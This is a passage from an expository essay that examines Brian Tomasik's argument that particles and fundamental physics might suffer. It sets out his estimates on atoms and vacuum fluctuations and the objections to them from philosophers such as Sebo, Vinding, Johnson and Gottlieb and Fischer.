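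It is also unclear whether atoms are the right things to count. Tomasik cites the physicist Sean Carroll's view that the universe consists of fields, and that an electron is an excitation of the electron field, like a wave in an ocean. Counting excitations gives an enormous number, but there is only one electron field. The philosopher Barry Dainton argues that special relativity also poses a problem for panpsychists when they consider what it would be like to be a ray of light. He suggests that one radical solution is to deny that light exists. Tomasik concedes that adding up the parts of the universe is "ultimately" misguided, because the universe is one whole. For now he would count both the parts and the larger systems they form, which makes the total depend even more on how we divide things.

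### Waiting for the vacuum

Someone could give each atom so little moral weight, much less than 10<sup>−70</sup> of a person's, that the number of atoms would not make their suffering outweigh all other suffering. Tomasik replies that suffering in physics would still outweigh it in the long run because physics will outlast every mind.

He generously supposes that intelligent computation continues until the last protons and neutrons have decayed, which he puts at 10<sup>200</sup> years at most. Space will still contain vacuum energy after that. On the usual popular picture, pairs of "virtual" particles keep appearing in it and vanishing again, and Tomasik thinks they should have some weight if ordinary particles do. As a finish line he takes an estimate of when a quantum fluctuation would produce a new big bang, 10^(10^(10^56)) years from now. Written out, that number is a 1 followed by 10^(10^56)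 zeros. Dividing it by the time available to intelligence gives

10^(10^(10^56)) / 10^200 = 10^(10^(10^56) − 200).

Subtracting 200 from that exponent makes no noticeable difference, so almost any positive weight for the vacuum would be enough. Tomasik says the argument also applies to people who think consciousness is an objective property that a thing either has or lacks. Even if they give virtual particles only a 10^(−10^(10^55)) probability of being conscious, the length of time more than offsets that low probability.

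That last step relies on a tiny probability that nobody has evidence to distinguish from zero, or from a vastly smaller number. It also makes the conclusion depend completely on a forecast in cosmology, and Tomasik himself says that current cosmology is likely to change.

He cites one possible change. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that empty space eventually stops fluctuating. An expanding universe like ours approaches de Sitter space as its matter thins out. Once that space has settled, its quantum state no longer changes. A particle detector there would register heat, but there are no detectors, and nothing fluctuates without a changing state or a device that records events.

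Tomasik describes this as the claim that vacuum fluctuations don't exist, which is slightly too strong. Boddy and colleagues accept vacuum fluctuations as an unavoidable spread in the results that measurements would give, but deny that this spread is a process in time. The difference hardly helps for Tomasik's purposes, because a spread of possible results in which nothing ever happens is an even worse candidate for suffering than two protons. Their argument fails if a region of space has only a finite number of independent quantum states, because the region will then eventually return close to earlier states and fluctuations will come back. The result also depends on which version of quantum mechanics is right.

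Tomasik accepts that this makes his case "less of a slam dunk". He relies instead on ordinary matter and energy, which still vastly outnumber minds and will probably go on changing long after computation becomes impossible. He adds that the numbers could also be too high if we live in a computer simulation, because its makers have probably saved effort by not simulating most of the physics we think is there.

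### What large totals do and don't imply

The atom count and the vacuum argument both assume that suffering adds up without limit. Someone who thinks that tiny harms can never add up to a great one, or that their total approaches a ceiling, can accept every number above and still give people priority. Both arguments also assume that a particle has more than zero moral weight, which follows from Tomasik's graded view but not from graded views in general.

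Tomasik also has an argument that doesn't use numerical estimates. He considers a graph of total suffering against the size of the things that suffer. He says that most functions on an interval are highest at one end, and that a peak in the middle requires a more complex shape. So he finds it plausible that the most suffering is in either the smallest things or the largest, perhaps a single mind the size of the multiverse.

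This holds if total suffering steadily rises or steadily falls as size increases. But total suffering is the number of beings multiplied by their weight, and as beings get bigger, their number falls while their weight rises, so the total can easily be highest at a middle size. The table uses Tomasik's population figures with invented weights. An insect always counts for a millionth of a person. In the "slow fall" column, a bacterium counts for 10<sup>−15</sup> and an atom for 10<sup>−50</sup>. In the "fast fall" column, they count for 10<sup>−25</sup> and 10<sup>−100</sup>.

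| Beings | Number | Total, slow fall | Total, fast fall | Total, zero below insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Insects | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Bacteria | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>5</sup> | 0 |
| Atoms | 10<sup>80</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 0 |

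Atoms dominate only in the slow-fall column. Insects, which are neither the smallest things nor the largest, dominate in the other two. In the fast-fall column they do so without any cutoff, so a person can agree with Tomasik that everything matters slightly and still reject his claim about scale.

A large total of suffering also matters to a decision only if the people deciding can change it. Suppose an atom's moral weight is 10<sup>−60</sup> of a person's, so that the atoms of the universe count for as much as 10<sup>20</sup> people. The Earth contains about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms, so ending the suffering of all of them would achieve one ten-billionth as much as ending one person's suffering. At that weight, physics becomes a priority only for a civilisation that can alter a large part of the universe.

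Tomasik therefore looks to a distant future in which a superintelligent civilisation might do this. He wonders whether the sun contains more painful processes than asteroids, or whether dense stars contain less suffering than diffuse ones, and admits that comparing them is "almost an absurd task at present". If sentience is proportional to energy, conservation of energy may mean that nobody can change how much sentience exists.

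The most drastic possibility Tomasik discusses is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at nearly the speed of light and makes chemistry as we know it impossible. He calls triggering it a very bad idea, since it would destroy almost everything people value and the new state might contain more suffering. He mentions it to show that there may be ways to change physics that nobody has thought of. But an unknown method is as likely to make things worse as better, and he accepts that future people might make physics more active and add to its suffering.

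### Elephants, envelopes and wagers

If people are unsure how much moral weight an atom has, Tomasik warns them against acting as if atoms matter just because far more would be at stake if they did.

In an essay on the two-envelopes problem, also on Reducing Suffering, he explains the mistake using a choice between sparing one human from pain and sparing two elephants. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an elephant counts as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts a quarter as much. If we set the human's worth at 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25, so we should help the elephants. If we instead set the two elephants' combined worth at 1, the human is worth either 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so we should help the human.

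The same thing happens with atoms. Suppose an atom's weight is equally likely to be 10<sup>−60</sup> or 10<sup>−90</sup> of a person's.

| Unit | Expected value of all atoms | Expected value of all humans |
|---|---|---|
| One person = 1 | about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| One atom = 1 | 10<sup>80</sup> | about 5 × 10<sup>99</sup> |

The total for atoms is larger by a factor of about 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> in the first row and smaller by a factor of about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> in the second. But the two weights belong to different moral views, which have no common scale. Multiplying all of one view's values by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks actions, yet it gives that view far more influence on the average.

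*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* defends using the human unit. We know directly how bad our own pain is, and learning more about neurons doesn't change that. We are unsure how much of the same thing exists elsewhere, which is largely a factual question. The paper compares discovering animal consciousness to learning that ice is water, which means there is more water in the world than we thought. This is a good answer for people who think there is a fact about what chickens feel, but it is less useful to Tomasik, who thinks the weight of an electron is partly a choice. The paper also doesn't endorse concern for electrons. It says that setting priorities by a tiny probability that overlapping systems in a brain, differing by one electron, each count separately would be "far too fanatical".

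Tomasik points out that the envelopes problem doesn't affect his main argument, because someone who has settled on 10<sup>−60</sup> can multiply without averaging over different moral views. The problem only stops people who are unsure which view is right from reaching the same conclusion by averaging.

He is also wary of Pascalian wagers, arguments in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny probability or weight. He considers them brittle because people can invent any number of them, each with a different consideration that dominates everything else, and because new discoveries can easily overturn them. He takes this one seriously because it now seems to follow from views he holds for other reasons. That is a fair defence of relying on the number of atoms, since the atoms certainly exist, but a weaker defence of the hope that somebody will find a way to help them, because that hope still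 looks like a gamble on a tiny chance.

Arepo, a commenter on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, suggested that we can ignore suffering in physics. If we have no idea how grains of sand feel, we should treat our unknown effects on them as equally likely to be good or bad, so they cancel out. Tomasik reasoned the same way in 2006, but he now replies that a little more thought might reveal an imbalance. He also says that happiness and suffering don't cancel for someone who gives suffering more weight. If physics contains 100 units of each and suffering counts double, the balance is −100, and less physics would be better. But Arepo's argument was that our effects cancel, not that the feelings do, and to answer it this way we would still need to know which of our actions lead to less physics.

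### What Tomasik does about it

Tomasik favors dividing his time and resources among several causes, even if one of them involves far more suffering than the rest. He calls this moral pluralism, and it resembles a model by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in which moral views share power as parties do in a parliament. A plausible division, he writes, gives 10% of his resources to clearly important suffering such as that of higher animals, 25% to insects and other creatures of doubtful sentience, 40% to digital minds in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative questions, including physics. When a policy would help one of these causes and harm another, he imagines their representatives bargaining.

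None of these percentages comes from the calculations. Someone who accepted the numbers, saw a way to act on them and wanted only to minimise total suffering would devote all their effort to physics. Tomasik divides his effort partly to avoid the conclusion that we should all work to save "the suffering neutrinos and gluons". He says this division has also made the subject easier to think about, because physics can no longer displace his other concerns.

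Tomasik is not even sure whether physics is bad on the whole. He expects processes that resemble seeking to be about as common as those that resemble avoiding, so he thinks a typical person would be about as likely to judge that happiness outweighs suffering as the reverse. This makes him doubt whether people who share his priorities should promote the issue, though he leaves the question open. If the public came to care about atoms and decided that they were happy, it might try to create more of them, and he suspects that creating more physics is easier than removing it. But people concerned about suffering could influence the debate by starting it, and superintelligent machines might think of the idea even if nobody promoted it.

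### Insects, microbes and Jeff Sebo

Academic philosophers have encountered similar problems when considering larger beings, such as insects. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, cites Tomasik's work on wild animals and asks what utilitarians should say about vast numbers of tiny minds. The title adapts Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. In Sebo's version, the huge population consists of insects. If ants would experience more pleasure in total than humans, utilitarians should prefer to create the ants, other things being equal.

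Sebo calls another case "Pascal's bugging". Suppose each microbe has an astronomically low chance of being sentient and would feel astronomically little if it were. With enough microbes, their total expected welfare still exceeds ours. Tomasik's argument about the vacuum has the same structure, but Sebo treats the sentience of microbes as an unknown fact, so he can average over the possibilities without running into the two-envelopes problem so directly.

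Sebo lists ways to avoid these conclusions, such as denying that the best world is the one with the largest total, or ignoring extremely small probabilities. He prefers to accept both conclusions in theory and limit them in practice, because we know little about how to help insects, and humanity's survival may do more for future minds of every kind. He distinguishes between having no knowledge or power and having very little. If we have none, we can set microbes aside, but if we have very little, their numbers may still make up for it. Tomasik's reply to Arepo relies on the same distinction, and our current knowledge of what would be good for an electron looks much closer to none.

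Sebo (2025), in *The moral circle*, extends the case to a general rule that anything with a non-negligible chance of mattering deserves consideration. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how quickly such reasoning leads to radical conclusions. If there are 10<sup>19</sup> insects and each has a millionth of a person's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity equals that of 10<sup>13</sup> people, over a thousand times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that Sebo approaches such conclusions and then retreats to moderate advice. For example, they find his grounds unclear when he says he shouldn't devote his life to the microbes in his body.

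Tomasik also backs away from what his arithmetic implies, and he goes further because he starts from a much larger total. But he explains that his percentages are a choice about how to live with several moral outlooks, and he doesn't claim that the arithmetic supports them.

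## Do the strange conclusions refute the arguments?

Many people think it is obvious that electrons don't suffer. Anyone who is sure of this can reject Tomasik's premises without finding the mistake in them. This is a reductio ad absurdum. The premises lead to an absurd conclusion, so at least one of them must be false. Logicians call this step modus tollens. Tomasik agrees that the premises lead to the conclusion, but he accepts the premises and therefore accepts the conclusion, which is modus ponens.

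Both inferences are valid. They only rule out accepting P while denying Q, so the reader has to judge whether P is more credible than the denial of Q. Suppose a reader gives a 1% chance to the claim that atoms collectively matter more than humanity. The reader agrees that this claim follows from three premises: that anything that behaves in the right way is sentient, that an atom behaves that way more than 10<sup>−70</sup> as much as a person does, and that tiny amounts of suffering add up without limit. The premises' chances of being false must then total at least 99%, so at least one premise has a 33% chance or more of being false. But the reader could still consider each premise 67% likely, if they think exactly one is false. An absurd conclusion is therefore good evidence that at least one premise is false, but it may be weak evidence against any particular premise.

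### Searle's stone and Ward's atoms

In "Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science", Searle distinguishes a thirsty person, who really wants water, from a "thirsty" lawn, which only behaves as if it did. He warns that if we deny this distinction, everything in the universe has desires, because everything behaves with some regularity. A dropped stone would want to reach the centre of the earth, and would follow the rule S = ½gt<sup>2</sup> to do so, where S is the distance it falls in time t and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

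In the game essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik accepts the conclusion that Searle rejects: "Searle's modus tollens is my modus ponens". Searle also invites readers to try, in real life, to believe that the nerves of the gut perceive and decide just as the brain does. Tomasik agrees that the two differ greatly, but only in degree. He argues that even choosing a college, a seemingly clear case of pursuing a goal, looks as mechanical as natural selection inside the brain, where inclinations towards different colleges compete and the strongest wins.

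Searle's formula is a problem for this reply because, like the Goomba's rule for turning round, it already predicts the motion without reference to a goal. Tomasik points out that describing things in terms of goals and purposes is sometimes easier, even in physics. People can predict the slope of a heap of sand by imagining that someone designed it to settle at that angle, which is much simpler than calculating the motion of each grain. But that shows only that the description is convenient for us, not that the sand has a goal or purpose.

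The Christian philosopher Keith Ward said that if he thought people were only complicated physical mechanisms, he would give them "really no more respect than I would give to atoms". He meant this as a reason to think people are more than mechanisms. Tomasik again claims to reverse the argument in his physics essay on Reducing Suffering.

Tomasik can't simply reverse Ward's argument, though. If he accepted Ward's conditional and added that people are physical mechanisms, he would have to conclude that people deserve no more respect than atoms. He rejects that conclusion because a person is astronomically more complex than an atom. He keeps only the weaker idea that if people are mechanisms and deserve respect, then simpler mechanisms deserve a little. That follows only if the respect a mechanism deserves never falls to zero as it gets simpler, which is the assumption Muehlhauser rejected.

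### What could break the tie?

Tomasik gives some reasons to distrust the feeling of absurdity. People often say they don't care about insects because insects are so small, but size is different from complexity. If insect-sized devices crawling on the floor ran our brains' computations, he suggests, we might feel differently about where we step. He also cites the philosopher Peter Singer's account of a moral circle that has expanded over history. His other example is Kant, who believed reason alone could tell us that space obeys Euclid's geometry, a belief that general relativity later overturned.

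These cases show that a strong conviction can be wrong, but they are weak evidence that this one is. People who came to care about animals mostly recognised in them something they already cared about, such as pain, which nobody has found in an atom. The range of things people care about has also shrunk in places. Tomasik mentions the animism of many indigenous peoples as a sign that panpsychism comes naturally to humans, but many societies that once attributed minds to rivers and storms no longer do.

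Tomasik also answers, more personally, that he doesn't find the conclusion absurd. Critics tell him that morality should come from deep emotions rather than from extending an argument as far as it will go. He agrees, and says his concern for physics is partly emotional. A water droplet and a person are both collections of molecules that respond to outside influences. After absorbing his view of consciousness, he began to feel slight empathy for things like droplets, which he compares to the feelings of some mystics and environmentalists. When a commenter suggested that people profess concern for zooplankton to look unthreatening, Tomasik replied that he feels anguish at the zooplankton's suffering, as a mother does when her child suffers, and that his much weaker concern for physics is similar.

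Yet Tomasik also writes that his heart does not fully embrace the conclusion that physics dominates, because it "feels cold and abstract" compared with terrible suffering he can identify with. His feelings therefore support giving a droplet a tiny weight, but give much less support to multiplying that weight by the number of atoms in the universe. They also came after the theory, so they are not independent evidence for it. He doesn't need them to be, because he thinks a droplet's weight is partly a choice. But that means a reader who feels nothing for the droplet is equally free to give it no weight.

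### Jokes about electrons

Tomasik expected ridicule. In his preface, he repeats a joke that any sufficiently advanced consequentialism is indistinguishable from its own parody, then assures readers that he is sincere.

In Slate Star Codex's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017*, Scott Alexander describes meeting people at the conference who research suffering in physics. According to Alexander, they reason that the most important cause might be to find out whether particles can suffer "and, if so, how to destroy physics". He then quotes a much more conditional passage from Tomasik's essay. In it, Tomasik considers what a civilisation could do if vacuum decay, a spreading bubble that would destroy chemistry, "did look beneficial". The civilisation could wait until its own life was almost over, make sure that it would not cut short the lives of distant aliens, and then try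 to start the decay. Tomasik ends the passage by denying that vacuum decay is the solution. Alexander's summary still has some basis, because Tomasik does discuss shrinking the multiverse or making physics less active, if either is possible.

Alexander doesn't attack any of Tomasik's premises. He thinks that analysing morality with mathematical models leads people to frightening conclusions, but he ends up admiring the people who reach them. A commenter called Dedicating Ruckus was harsher, concluding that any ethics that requires people to destroy the universe to minimise suffering is leading them towards enormous harm. This is a real reductio of minimising suffering above all else, but it has no bearing on whether electrons matter slightly.

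The philosopher Marcus Arvan published an April Fools' post in 2018 about the dangers of combining utilitarianism with panpsychism. In the part that Tomasik quotes, the universe faces 10<sup>2500</sup> years of increasing pain as everything drifts apart. But a quantum event might eventually produce a new spacetime singularity, a single instant of infinite happiness that would outweigh all the misery before it.

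Arvan's joke assumes that happiness can make up for suffering, so that one instant of infinite happiness cancels any finite torment. Tomasik gives suffering more weight than happiness, and he finds it terrifying that others might accept such a trade. He also doubts that matter suffers as it drifts apart, since it might prefer to spread out and "calm down". His reply has the same difficulty as the earlier case of repulsion and attraction, because the same expansion could be agony or relief.

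*Every moment of an electron's existence is suffering*, a satirical 2022 forum post by the user D0TheMath, makes this problem even clearer. It multiplies 10<sup>80</sup> electrons by a 1% chance that panpsychism is true, which gives 10<sup>78</sup> electrons in expectation. It then infers what electrons want from how they move, as economists infer people's preferences from what they buy. Electrons move towards positrons, their antiparticles, and the two annihilate on contact. The post concludes that electrons must be suicidal, that their lives must therefore be unbearable, and that effective altruists should eliminate them.

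Tomasik doesn't treat panpsychism as a hypothesis with a probability, so the 1% step is not his. But the post only extends his method of reading avoidance into an electron's movements, and it also shows how little that method can establish. An electron is attracted just as strongly to a proton at the same distance, and can remain with it in a hydrogen atom for billions of years, so the same attraction could be interpreted as a wish to die or to have company.

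The animal advocate Matt Ball had already objected to Tomasik's view of game characters in *Loving the Game More than the Players* (2021). He wrote that talk of obligations to the blocks in *SimCity* "makes a mockery of morality", though he allowed that machine sentience might need attention one day. When the electron post appeared, Ball called it the "definitive rebuttal" of effective altruism's approach to the world and praised it in the comments as funny and irrefutable. The post's author replied that it wasn't meant to show that the movement had become too strange, and that most of its points about electrons were philosophically flawed. Ball mainly objects to adding up interests and favouring whichever total is largest. Someone can share this objection to aggregation while still giving an electron a little weight.

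### People who feel no pain

Magnus Vinding also wants to reduce suffering, and he takes Tomasik's question seriously. His *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* starts with people whose genes apparently leave them unable to feel pain or suffer. Their brains contain the same kinds of particles as everyone else's, along with cells, electrical signals and a great deal of information processing. So none of these can be enough to produce suffering. Anyone who is free of suffering for a moment provides similar evidence.

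Someone who defends the idea of suffering in physics could say that such a brain contains suffering the person can't detect. Vinding replies that the processes the person does experience are also made of particles but aren't painful.

This is a good argument against someone who thinks a person's experience is made up of the experiences of particles. It is weaker against Tomasik, because he counts the suffering of parts in addition to the suffering of the whole. On his view, a particle's suffering need not appear in the person's experience, just as a country can prosper while one citizen has a toothache. The suffering would also be too small to notice if an atom's weight is 10<sup>−50</sup> of a person's, since the 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> atoms in a human body would together count for 7 × 10<sup>−23</sup> of a person. The atoms of the observable universe would still count for as much as 10<sup>30</sup>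 people.

This reply also limits the evidence Tomasik can use. If no amount of reported contentment is evidence against suffering in particles, then experience can't be evidence for it either, and his case depends entirely on the resemblance between particles and animals.

Vinding next argues against that resemblance. In animals, suffering depends on particular genes and neural structures, and damage to them can remove it. If suffering were a general feature of matter or of information processing, we would expect it to accompany a much wider range of structures. Vinding compares suffering to wanting to attend a Taylor Swift concert to share it with one's Instagram followers. Nobody is unsure whether electrons want this, because we know how much machinery such a wish requires. Vinding admits that suffering is a much broader category, but it may also require more machinery than we realise.

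This is a stronger objection because it uses Tomasik's own standard. A functionalist should care about which functions suffering involves. The more specific those functions are, the faster the weight should fall as systems lose them, and it may fall far below 10<sup>−70</sup> before we reach systems as simple as an atom. But the evidence comes only from animals, so it can't rule out suffering that arises in a completely different way.

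Vinding also doubts that the question deserves much priority. One reason is the view that tiny discomforts can't add up to extreme suffering. Another is the risk of a future containing astronomical numbers of clearly tormented beings. He adds that every Pascalian wager has counter-wagers. For example, believing in God to avoid hell might slightly raise the chance that future people create infinite universes in which copies of the believer suffer forever. Likewise, promoting concern for electrons might increase extreme suffering by distracting people from worse problems or by making everyone who works on suffering look crazy. Vinding doesn't claim that it would, but he objects to considering one speculative effect and ignoring the others. Tomasik largely agrees and is unsure whether to promote the issue.

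### A bag of popcorn

In 2017, Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for a mathematical description of experience, objected that nobody can settle disputes about who suffers if suffering has no objective definition. Tomasik thinks animals suffer on a vast scale. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also identifies consciousness with computation, is confident that they don't suffer, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson saw little hope of agreement about electrons or future machines if people who share a view of consciousness can't agree about dogs.

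He illustrated the problem with a bag of popcorn. If someone shakes the bag, then under some interpretations the moving kernels are a computer simulating a person being tortured, and under others they aren't. Someone who identifies suffering with computation therefore can't say whether shaking the bag tortured anyone.

Putnam's theorem about automata relies on the same kind of mapping. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. We can divide a minute into four parts and call the popcorn's exact physical condition in each part p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub>. All four differ, because light, heat and gravity from outside keep changing the bag. If we define A as "p<sub>1</sub> or p<sub>3</sub>" and B as "p<sub>2</sub> or p<sub>4</sub>", the popcorn has run the program. The same method works for a program of any length.

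Tomasik can apply both of his criteria here. The popcorn lacks counterfactual robustness, because these definitions cover only what actually happened. If someone had shaken the bag harder, the popcorn would have reached a condition matching neither A nor B. The interpretation is also contorted, because finding a tortured person in the popcorn requires a list of definitions about as long as the simulation itself, and the simulation's structure then comes from the list rather than the popcorn.

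Johnson also cited a harder case from Scott Aaronson, in which a computer simulates someone's brain in encrypted form and the only key is in another galaxy. Nobody nearby could recognise the simulation, because the machine appears to be shuffling meaningless symbols. But by Tomasik's criteria the simulation still seems to be real, because the key is short compared with the simulation and would decode the machine's states whatever the simulated person did.

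The criteria can therefore do more than Johnson's example suggests, but they don't determine how contorted an interpretation can be before it stops counting. Tomasik grants that there is no objective fact about which computation a physical system performs, and says only that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others. Johnson agreed with this point and urged him to turn it into a systematic rule.

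When they debated this online, Johnson imagined campaigning against "blegblarg", something terrible and widespread that has no correct definition. Tomasik replied that people campaign against obscenity in this way, and that biologists study life without knowing exactly where it begins. Johnson then said that a phrase like "protons oppress electrons" is obviously nonsense, because words lose their meaning so far from ordinary use. Tomasik denied that it was nonsense, saying that if justice were his basic goal, he would wonder how far down to extend it. He conceded that "suffering" loses much of its meaning when applied to physics, but asked whether enough remains to engage our sympathies slightly.

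Johnson is right that this makes some disputes impossible to resolve. He also warned that it is dangerous to treat suffering as supremely bad while leaving everyone free to define it, because that could justify almost anything. An objective definition would be useful, but that isn't evidence that one exists. Even if we found one, it might not agree with common sense. Integrated information theory offers an exact measure of consciousness, yet it implies that hydrogen ions have some.

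### What philosophers say about electrons

Most academic panpsychists believe in the inner experience that Tomasik rejects. Howe's master's thesis at the University of Missouri, *If Matter Matters* (2015), defends this kind of panpsychism against the charge of absurdity. Tomasik cites it as one of the few works on the ethics of panpsychism and reports its conclusion that electrons would not deserve moral consideration even if panpsychism were true.

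Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) reach nearly the opposite view in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*. They consider Russellian panpsychism, which starts from the idea that physics describes what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves. Russellian panpsychists hold that mass and charge are forms of experience, and that human consciousness is built from them. On this view, electrons are conscious by definition.

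Even if electrons have experiences, it doesn't follow that they can feel good or bad. Gottlieb and Fischer imagine Grey, who only ever sees a uniform grey field and may have no welfare at all. But they doubt that electrons are like Grey, because panpsychists want to explain pain, such as the pain of a broken bone, completely by the experiences of the particles involved. It is hard to see how those experiences could explain pain if none of them were pleasant or unpleasant.

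Gottlieb and Fischer add that electrons exist for as long as the universe does, so even a faint experience could accumulate. An electron that has existed for nearly 14 billion years is over 170 million times as old as an 80-year-old person. But if it feels less than about a 170-millionth as much per year as the person does, it has still felt less in total, and nobody can estimate that rate.

Gottlieb and Fischer then argue that none of this gives us a reason to act differently. When an electron and a positron annihilate, we can't tell whether the electron has lost a good future or escaped a bad one. If eels kept away from each other, their evolution and physiology would help us work out whether they disliked company, but electrons have neither. Electrons may be like sentient aliens too far away for us to affect. Gottlieb and Fischer consider whether we are obliged at least to study electrons'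 welfare because there are so many of them, and reply that the chance of learning anything is vanishingly small.

This is also their answer to the reductio. They recall that the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that all possible worlds are real, said an incredulous stare is not an argument. A strange theory becomes much harder to accept if it also implies that people should behave terribly. They think panpsychism's benefits could be worth its strangeness, since it may not change how we behave. Tomasik can only partly use this defence, because he hopes that a future civilisation will find something to do about suffering in physics.

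Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, question whether electrons have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Such experiences might arise when neutral ones combine in the right way. They also answer Tomasik's claim about nociception in electrons by pointing out that two electrons might separate because distance is pleasant rather than to escape pain.

Parts of the brain are a more troubling case than electrons. In *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, Coleman (2025) presents a letter from his own visual cortex, signed Vincent. Vincent complains of working day and night without pay, choice or a body of its own, and points out that it has far more neurons than a cat. It isn't in pain, but it worries about the circuits that produce pain and nausea. Coleman is arguing against panpsychists who believe in God, who would have to explain why God allows so many hidden lives of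 servitude. His example also weakens the defence that panpsychism changes nothing in practice, because drugs and surgery affect brain circuits, and we know much more about what those circuits do than about what an electron might want.

Morozov (2025), in *Нормативная проблема для панпсихизма* ("The normative problem for panpsychism"), concludes that the ethical consequences count heavily against the theory. Panpsychists could say that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, or that particles have only the ingredients of consciousness. They could also separate consciousness from moral value, or revise ethics to include everything they consider conscious. Morozov argues that each option is either hard to believe or removes the reason for being a panpsychist, so panpsychism doesn't fit well with the rest of what we believe. Tomasik has already chosen to revise his ethics. Morozov's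 objection can't move him, because he is at least as confident in his view of consciousness as he is in the claim that nonliving things don't matter.
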